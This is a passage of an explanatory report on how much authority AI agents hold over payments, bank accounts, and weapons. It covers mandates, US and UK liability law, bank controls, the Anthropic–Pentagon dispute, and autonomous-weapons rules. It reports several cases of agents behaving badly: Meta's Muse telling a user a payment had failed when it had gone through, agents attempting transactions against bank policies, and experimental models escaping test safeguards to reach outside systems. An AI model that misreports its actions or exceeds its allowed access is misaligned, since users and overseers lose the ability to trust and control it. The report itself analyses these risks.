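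Muse can pay in several ways, including with a virtual card from the payment company Stripe that works only for the approved purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). This limits the agent's permission as well as its authority. A stolen card number would be of little use for anything else, unlike the PocketOS token that could delete a whole company's data.

Neither design helps much if the user approves an order without reading it. GeekRadar points out that an order for the wrong shoe size at the correct price looks plausible. The agent can also misreport what it has done. A reporter for The Information described one such case in *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. According to a summary in Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), Muse told the reporter that a hotel payment had failed when it had gone through. Muse had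 also booked two rooms for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one.

For now, the agent can spend no more than the approved total. OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents handle whole purchases within limits on amount, category or time. Replacing prior approval with these limits would give the agent real authority over money.

So far, the companies' stated reasons for widening access have had little to do with error rates. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company released Dots to Pro subscribers first because Dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would show how people use them. OpenAI attributes the December expansion to better efficiency. Meta had to ask Stripe to raise Muse's credit limits in the first week because, Zuckerberg said, people were buying more than anyone had expected.

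The break-even calculation in the first section shows roughly when a user could sensibly stop approving orders. Suppose each approval takes 20 seconds of the user's time, worth about 10 cents, and approvals catch 80% of bad orders. If a bad order costs the user $10 because the shop takes returns, approval is worth dropping once fewer than 1 order in 80 is bad. It would take about 240 purchases without a mistake to show that the rate is that low. If a bad order costs $500 because nobody will refund it, the threshold is 1 in 4,000, and it would take about 12,000 purchases without a mistake to show that the rate is below it.

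With 10 million users, Meta could reach 12,000 purchases very quickly, but it would still need a reliable way to find out which ones were wrong. The calculation also suggests that a price cap alone is a poor limit, because buying a returnable $1,000 laptop can be safer to delegate than buying a nonrefundable $300 airline ticket.

### How a signed mandate records what the user allowed

If the user is not there to approve an order, the shop and the bank need other proof of what the user wanted. One such proof is a payment mandate, a digital document that states what an agent may buy and is signed so that any change can be detected. Google published an open standard for these mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies.

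In that first version, a purchase with the user absent works roughly like this:

1. The user tells the agent what she wants, such as a return flight to Denver in May for under $400. The agent turns this into an "intent mandate" with the route, the dates, the maximum price and an expiry time.
2. She checks the mandate and her phone signs it.
3. The agent finds a flight. The airline sends back a signed description of the exact ticket, price and terms, called a cart.
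4. Software compares the cart with the intent mandate. If they match, the purchase can go ahead. If she were present, she would sign the cart itself.
5. The card network and her bank receive a separate "payment mandate", which tells them that an agent was involved and whether she was present.

The signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays on the phone, and anyone may have the public key. The phone computes a short fingerprint of the mandate *m*, called a hash and written H(*m*), and uses the private key to produce a signature *s* from it. The bank can use the public key to check that *s* matches H(*m*). If someone changes "$400" to "$900", the hash changes and the check fails. Without the private key, producing a new signature that passes is practically impossible.

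So the signature can prove that her phone approved a particular text, but not that the text matches what she meant. If she never mentioned refunds, the mandate may allow a non-refundable ticket. If the agent wrote "$400 before taxes" and she signed without noticing, the record will count against her.

A cap in a mandate is also useful only if somebody enforces it, because an agent that ignores its instructions may ignore the mandate too. The protection is stronger if the card network issues a token limited to $400, so that a larger payment fails whatever the agent does.

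### A $900 ticket under US rules

Suppose the agent buys a non-refundable ticket to Denver for $900 anyway. If the customer approved the order on her phone, she will almost certainly have to pay, because the screen showed the $900 price. Who has to pay is less clear if she gave the agent a stored card or a login and it paid without asking her.

If she pays by credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. But the Act counts a payment as unauthorised only if someone else made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and she got no benefit from it. Her instruction gave the agent actual authority to spend up to $400. Apparent authority is the authority an outsider can reasonably infer from her behaviour, and an airline that receives a working card from an agent she chose has no obvious reason to suspect that she set a spending limit.

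A federal appeals court applied this rule to a person in 1991, in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems*. A company had given a pilot a fuel card, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for flights the company said it had not agreed to pay for. The court refused to apply the $50 limit, because fuel sellers could reasonably assume the pilot had authority to use the card. A bank could make the same argument about the ticket.

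Credit-card customers can also dispute a charge when a seller fails to deliver what it promised. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that users keep their card's existing rights in eligible disputes. Those rights would help a customer if the airline cancelled the flight and kept the money, but they do little if it delivered exactly the ticket that her agent ordered.

Debit cards and bank transfers come under a different law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation E. A customer whose card is stolen usually loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she ignores her statements for over 60 days.

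Those limits don't apply when a customer has given someone her card or password. The official commentary on Regulation E uses the example of a relative or colleague who spends more than the customer agreed to. She is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. A customer who switches off an agent in its app might therefore still be liable for its transfers if it can still access her account and she hasn't told the bank.

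These rules refer to a payment by another "person", and software is not a person. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that existing US law cannot hold an agent itself responsible. This probably doesn't help the customer, because the bank still has a good argument that the payment was authorised. If a court treats the agent as her tool, she made the payment. If it treats the company running the agent as the payer, she gave that company access.

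In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, objects to this way of thinking about delegation, arguing that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". The distinction fits the Denver ticket well, since the customer wanted the agent to spend money but never agreed to let it decide that $900 was acceptable. But under the payment rules, it mostly matters whether the customer gave someone access, and she did.

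A signed mandate could help her. If the bank received a mandate with a $400 limit and still paid $900, the bank would find it much harder to claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority for the full amount. The airline could still say it never saw the limit. No court has had to decide how much weight such a mandate carries under either law.

Her quickest remedy is to cancel the flight under US aviation rules rather than rely on payment law. Airlines have long had to let passengers who book directly at least a week before departure cancel within 24 hours without penalty, or hold a fare for that long. She can probably get all her money back if the agent tells her about the purchase promptly, but she may find out too late to cancel if it reports that the payment failed, as Muse did with the hotel.

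Otherwise she could make a claim against the agent's developer, though few people would go to court over $500. She would have to show that the company broke its contract, was careless, or misled her about what the agent could do, and its terms of service might limit what she could recover.

### The same ticket in Britain

British law gives her better arguments, though they might not succeed. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if she consented to it in the form she had agreed with her bank. The bank must prove that she did, and a record that someone used her card or password is not necessarily enough. If she did not consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, though she may have to bear up to £35 of the loss.

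Suppose the limit was £400 and the agent paid £900 with her debit card. She could argue that she consented only to payments below £400. The bank could reply that she let the agent act for her and that the payment used her credentials. It might add that she broke the card's terms by handing those credentials over. If that amounted to gross negligence, she would lose the protection entirely. The Treasury made the regulations in 2017, before agents like this existed, and they don't resolve the dispute.

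Another regulation might suit her case better. A customer has eight weeks to request a refund of a card payment she authorised if her authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the seller took more than she could reasonably have expected. This rule is usually applied to hotels and car rental companies, which often take card details before they know the final bill. An open instruction to an agent looks similar. The bank's best answer would be that the authorisation did state the amount, because the agent agreed to exactly £900 at the checkout.

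The Consumer Credit Act 1974 generally protects a credit card customer from losses when someone else uses her account, unless that person was acting as her agent or the law treats them as one. Parliament meant a human agent, and a court would have to decide whether software, or the company operating it, counts. The Act also makes the card company share responsibility when a seller breaks its contract on a purchase of more than £100 and up to £30,000. As in the US, this shared responsibility does not help the customer when the airline has done nothing wrong.

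| What happened | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the full price | Customer | Customer |
| The agent exceeded her limit on a credit card | Customer, because of apparent authority | Unclear, because it depends on whether the agent legally acted for her |
| The agent exceeded her limit on a debit card | Customer, unless she had already told the bank to stop it | Unclear, because it depends on what she consented to |
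| A thief used her card details without any agent | Mostly the bank | Mostly the bank |

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The scheme assumes that the fraudster deceived a person. In December 2026, the defence think tank RUSI asked in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* who should bear the loss when a fraudster deceives only the agent, and argued that regulation had not yet caught up. A bank might refuse the refund because its customer was never deceived. That would be a strange result, since she would probably have got the refund if the fraudster had deceived her directly.

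### What British regulators expect of personal agents

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) coordinates the work of four British regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data-protection regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On 30 October 2026, before Muse or Dots had reached the UK, the four published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. It describes the work each regulator has under way and how existing law applies to personal agents.

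The regulators had set out much of their thinking in March in DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that is not official policy. The paper says a company remains responsible for obeying the law however independently its agent acts. It recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for human approval. It also warns that an agent may serve the interests of the company that runs it, possibly because of partnerships that users don't know about.

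That warning is relevant to Muse because Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov, and so could earn more by steering users towards shops that pay. An agent that books a more expensive flight might be making a mistake or might be ranking airlines by commission, and the customer can't easily tell which. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, which gives Meta a reason to be open about any such ranking.

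The regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November, in a letter published by the DRCF (2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open". Tom Loosemore, a former deputy director of the UK's Government Digital Service, thinks the government should also decide how agents may use public services on people's behalf, because technology companies will otherwise settle the matter by acting first.

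A week later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Companies have to work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, and others later, as they gain features.

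This leaves the developer responsible for noticing when its agent goes from giving information to providing a regulated service. An agent that finds a cheaper savings account is probably only giving information, but one that moves the user's savings there every month could well be providing a regulated service, even if the company added that ability in a routine update. The FCA has promised to update its page regularly.

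OpenAI made Dots available in the UK on 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet remained limited to the US.

### Why banks and shops turn agents away

A bank or shop can refuse to deal with an agent even if the customer has given it her password. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that several large US banks began restricting outside agents in October 2026. *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* (Tom's Hardware) reported that banks had found agents inside customers' accounts, and that some of the agents had tried to make transactions against the banks' policies. By mid-November JPMorgan and the brokerage Schwab were blocking agents. United Airlines announced on 11 November that it would stop agents from booking tickets.

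Banks have sound reasons to be wary of agents that log in with a customer's password. Such an agent can usually do everything the customer can, much as a coding agent inherits an engineer's permissions. She may want it only to check her balance, but the same login may let it send her savings abroad. An agent typing at machine speed from a data centre also looks a lot like a thief with a stolen password. If the bank routinely allows such logins, real thieves will be harder to spot.

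The rules on liability make banks even more cautious. If a customer disputes a payment, the bank has to show that it was authorised. In the US, the bank will often win if the customer gave the agent access, but it has to investigate first and may lose the customer anyway. A bank that blocks agents avoids these disputes and gives up very little income.

Shops have mixed incentives to let AI agents buy from them. Many already try to block bots, which can buy up all their concert tickets or games consoles within seconds. Rijo (2026), in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, points out that a shop with such defences may be unable to tell a real customer's agent from an unwanted bot. Shops also earn money from advertisements and unplanned purchases when people browse. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption because businesses are wary of giving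 up their relationship with customers.

The technical part of the problem looks solvable. OpenAI has asked shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method in which agents sign their requests so that shops can check who operates them. A shop could then admit ChatGPT's agents and keep out anonymous bots. Banks could issue logins that let an agent read a balance but not move money. Neither measure will help with shops that don't want agents at all.

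Amazon took that disagreement to court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon from inside the user's account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and of breaking federal and state laws against unauthorised access to computers. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the user and should have the same access, and it accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

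In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put her order on hold later that month while Perplexity appealed. The order was still on hold that spring, and the case had not gone to trial. Amazon was still blocking agents from buying on its site in November, according to Constantin.

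If Judge Chesney's reasoning stands, a user's consent will not be enough to let an agent into an account, and every website with a login will effectively decide which agents to admit. That would protect banks and their customers from agents with too much access. It would also let a dominant shop block agents that might find lower prices elsewhere, while offering its own shopping assistant. If Perplexity wins, shops and banks could still try to block agents by technical means, but their legal threats would be weaker.

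### Banks' own agents after July 2026

Banks can block an outside agent without giving up anything they have built. Several have restricted even their own agents. They have more to lose by doing this, because they have paid for these systems and expect them to save staff time.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got past the safeguards around a test and reached systems at outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident did not directly affect any financial company, but *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) called it a warning to banks that use agents.

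Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized banks had tightened control of their agents, and that several had set up internal teams to examine their systems.

| What the banks changed | Sources who described it |
|---|---|
| Cut the systems agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical ones | Four |
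| Restricted agents' credentials and kept test systems apart from daily operations | Two |
| Limited how long agents may keep working | One |
| Kept passwords and records out of agents' reach | One |
| Prepared backup plans in case an agent has to be shut down | One |

Reuters named neither the sources nor the banks, so readers cannot tell how many agents lost access or how much access each lost. The measures are plausible, and most are close to the safeguards that would have protected PocketOS. A limit on running time, which was not among those safeguards, gives staff a regular point at which to check an agent's work and leaves an agent that has gone wrong less time to do harm.

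The backup plans may turn out to be the most useful measure. If a bank gives a job to an agent and dismisses the people who did it, it cannot switch the agent off without stopping the work, even if it has the formal right to revoke the agent's authority. A bank that has practised working without the agent can withdraw it the same day.

No regulator had ordered any of this, and US bank supervisors do not require an agent to pass a particular test before a bank uses it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, which tells banks to check a model before they rely on it and to monitor it afterwards. The new version leaves out generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. The omission is odd because these are the models that worry banks most, though rules for them might well have been out of date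 within three months.

Banks must still operate safely, and guidance from 2023 holds them responsible for work they give to outside suppliers, which would include AI developers. They must also report a serious computer-security incident to their main regulator within 36 hours of confirming it. An examiner can therefore criticise a bank for giving an agent too much access, but the bank has to decide the limit itself.

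The banks' reaction shows that an accident at one company can reduce agents' authority at others within months. One of Reuters' sources said the incident had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models. A bank has reason to treat another company's accident as evidence about its own agents, since both companies' agents may run on the same underlying model. A bank also has much to lose from a similar accident.

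Banks can restrict agents faster than regulators can. A bank can cancel an agent's credentials in an afternoon, without the findings and hearings that California's DMV needs to restrict a robotaxi company. But a bank doesn't have to publish its conditions for restoring an agent's access, whereas the DMV has to announce what Waymo must demonstrate before its cars can return to the freeways. The bank can also relax its limits as quietly as it imposed them, perhaps because a competitor is saving money with fewer limits.

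It also depends on publicity. Banks reacted to the July incident because they heard about it. If a company discovers that its agent has accessed the wrong system and tells nobody, other companies running the same model have no reason to check their own agents.

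## Weapons: who may let a machine select and attack targets

The US Defense Department writes the rules for weapons that choose their own targets, decides which weapons meet them, and uses those weapons. A bank also decides for itself how much an agent may do, but outside examiners can object. The department's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

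The directive sets out when a weapon needs an extra review on top of the usual procurement steps, as Lawfare explains. It doesn't ban any kind of weapon. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to suspect a hidden stock of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought such weapons were prohibited.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

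Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human input once somebody has activated it. If an officer picks out a column of tanks on a screen and a drone only has to find and hit it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the drone searches an area and chooses which vehicles to attack, it is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can call off the attack.

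A semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank doesn't count as a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, the definition doesn't settle whether a person has still selected the targets.

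*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of war, points out that the definition of an autonomous weapon includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s.

A weapon's classification also depends on how the military intends to use it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The directive forbids commanders to go beyond a weapon's approval or exemption by modifying it or using it more autonomously.

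### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Main evidence | A design that leaves room for human judgement, limits attacks in time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Results of realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures |
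| Other conditions | A test plan and a preliminary legal review | Trained operators, a clear way to switch the weapon off, fast reprogramming and a full legal review |

If the weapon can't complete an attack within its limits on time and area, it must stop or ask an operator.

A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. That is stricter than California's rule for driverless cars, which lets Waymo replace its driving software without repeating the test miles. But the directive contains no passing score. Officials are to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and they decide what is acceptable.

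Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, such as incoming missiles. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive also doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

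In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define that term or set a time limit on waivers. The separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality still apply.

The directive requires monitoring after a weapon is fielded but has no procedure for revoking its approval. Presumably the officials who approved the weapon could withdraw that approval. Operators must also be able to deactivate the weapon, but they can do so only while they can communicate with it.

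In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by early September) and to review it every year. The Pentagon did not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest public version.

### How much human judgement is appropriate

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the phrase. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations (CNAS, 2023).

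Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship's gun that shoots at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone above a city. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the wording is ambiguous. The wording also sets no minimum level of human judgement, so officials could approve a weapon for which people decide only where to launch it and how long to let it search.

In June, US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

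The larger gap is software that chooses targets but doesn't fire. Suppose a language model ranks 200 suspected missile sites, and an officer approves the whole list in ten minutes. Every missile fired at those sites counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, even though the officer spent only three seconds on each. Similarly, the Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal formally made those decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. This is already a practical question, because the Pentagon has used AI-powered systems in its operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

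### Anthropic refuses two uses

Companies usually want gatekeepers to give their agents more authority. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to give its model, Claude, less.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

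That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

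President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work.

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic control. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a private company's managers. The department is already bound by the law of war and its own directive, and officers can't stop mid-operation to check whether a supplier's contract permits the next step. A supplier that sets two conditions today might add a third later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines". And because nobody can fully inspect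 a language model, the department has to trust the company that trains it.

Anthropic argues that it knows better than any customer where Claude fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Makers of other dangerous products restrict their use too. For instance, the maker of IDx-DR doesn't offer its eye scanner for patients already diagnosed with retinopathy.

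Anthropic's limit on weapons added a safeguard to Directive 3000.09, because the Pentagon can rewrite the directive or waive its review but would have needed Anthropic's consent to change the contract. That is why Anthropic valued the limit and Hegseth would not accept it. The safeguard was weak in practice, because Anthropic could not block a prohibited use or see how the military used Claude. It would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak.

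### Two courts disagree

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company had to fight in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had broken the law Hegseth relied on. The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which it would be unlikely to do with a suspected saboteur. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

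A week later, an under secretary insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington was reviewing the second designation, which it had refused in April to suspend. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply disagreed.

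On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company requested a rehearing. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

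Unpredictability alone can't justify singling out Anthropic, since every large language model is unpredictable. The government's better argument is that Anthropic has strong views on how the military should use Claude, and therefore a motive to build them into the next version. But the government had no evidence that Anthropic intended sabotage, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract. Notice & Comment also points out that the department bypassed ordinary procurement channels. Ending the contract would have left Claude in contractors' products. That might justify a rule about those products, but hardly a ban on unrelated business.

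The White House has since tried to prevent a similar dispute. Its June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change military AI without the government's approval. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as offering closer collaboration to companies that comply. A developer can still withhold a whole model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but will find it harder to sell one to the Pentagon with conditions attached.

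### When is a person too slow?

Speed is the best-known argument for letting weapons choose targets, and it is hard to rebut in missile defence. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 30 kilometres away will hit a ship in 100 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot, they can approve shots at only ten missiles in that time. If twenty arrive together, the other ten get through unless the ship's defences can fire without approval. The directive therefore exempts supervised defence against such attacks.

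An enemy that jams a drone's radio link also cuts off the person who was supposed to approve its attack. War on the Rocks cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that jamming makes AI-enabled weapons necessary. In February 2025 Russia deployed a drone called the V2U, which can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without any link.

But a military can often keep operating through jamming without letting the weapon choose its target. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue by themselves if they lost the signal. This works well against parked bombers but badly against vehicles that move or hide after the link fails. Against those vehicles, an army that waits for a person's approval may well lose to one that doesn't.

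The argument is weakest for planning. A staff that spends two days preparing a strike can spare an hour to check an AI system's list of targets. The enemy might move in that hour, but this is a risk to weigh case by case and doesn't justify removing the check altogether.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, an organisation devoted to autonomous weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes its purpose as uniting and improving the military's drone operations. The command would be the 12th combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct US forces (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each military service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November sets a target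 of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Under the current directive, combatant commanders use autonomous weapons but don't approve them. They do tell the Pentagon what they need, so the new command will probably become an influential advocate for faster approvals.

### Who answers for a wrong target

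Suppose the swarm that was chasing scattered tanks destroys a bus. The commander approved an attack on a real formation, the programmers did not know about the mission, and nobody can punish the drones. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible. The White House memorandum keeps commanders accountable, but that is fair only if they could foresee what the weapon might do. They can predict quite well what a radar-hunting drone will attack, but it is much harder to predict how a system trained on millions of images will classify an unfamiliar vehicle.

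The victims of a mistaken attack would bear most of the loss. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. A US appeals court rejected the families' claims against the government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system, because American law bars most claims arising from combat. The United States eventually paid the families $61.8 million as part of a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability. People near a battlefield have no protection similar to the rule that a robotaxi company must show it can pay $5 million before it carries passengers.

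Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict even if each one works as intended. Suppose two navies both program their drones to return fire. If one drone mistakes a flare for an attack, the two sides' drones could exchange hundreds of shots before either government finds out. Stock exchanges can halt trading when algorithms start driving prices down, but enemies in a war have no shared way to halt their weapons.

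Slower decisions leave time for second thoughts. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump approved a strike in return and then called it off, saying he had learned that about 150 people might die. But the lost aircraft had no crew, which made restraint easier, so uncrewed weapons may also calm a crisis as long as people still decide whether to respond.

### What outsiders can check

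Public evidence on how well these weapons perform is thin, and some of the best is more than 20 years old. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. They destroyed eight and probably the ninth, according to a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. Even if all nine engagements succeeded, the system's true failure rate could be as high as 28%, by the exact version of the 3/*n* rule. Patriots also shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The panel found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it.

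Human control has also failed in some cases. On the *Vincennes*, the Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A fair test would compare autonomous weapons with trained crews under the same pressure, but the Pentagon has published no such comparison for its newer weapons.

Even a large number of tests would leave doubt about how a weapon will perform in war, because an enemy will try to create conditions the tests didn't cover, for example by disguising its vehicles. Keeping test results secret serves a purpose, because an enemy could use a published list of a weapon's mistakes to cause them.

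But outsiders often can't even establish whether a person chose the target. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Information about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and the description of how operators control the Altius comes from the company that sells it. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no Pentagon statement ruling it out.

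Congress gets more information about these weapons than the public does. A December 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report periodically to the defence committees on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The committees can question officials and withhold money, but few of their members could evaluate a target-recognition test without expert help.

### The UN begins to write rules

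After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

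The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026 but does not have one, partly because of disagreement over definitions. The experts will have to settle some of the same questions that Directive 3000.09 leaves open. The talks take place under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so any member can block a text. If the experts use their full two years, they will finish in late 2028, about a year after the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating.

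## European Union: oversight rules postponed, product liability extended

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many decisions that civilian agents could make about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for these uses until December 2027. The Act leaves military systems to national governments.

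Until then, people must rely mainly on older, broader laws. Data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, and a new product liability directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Duties that depend on the use

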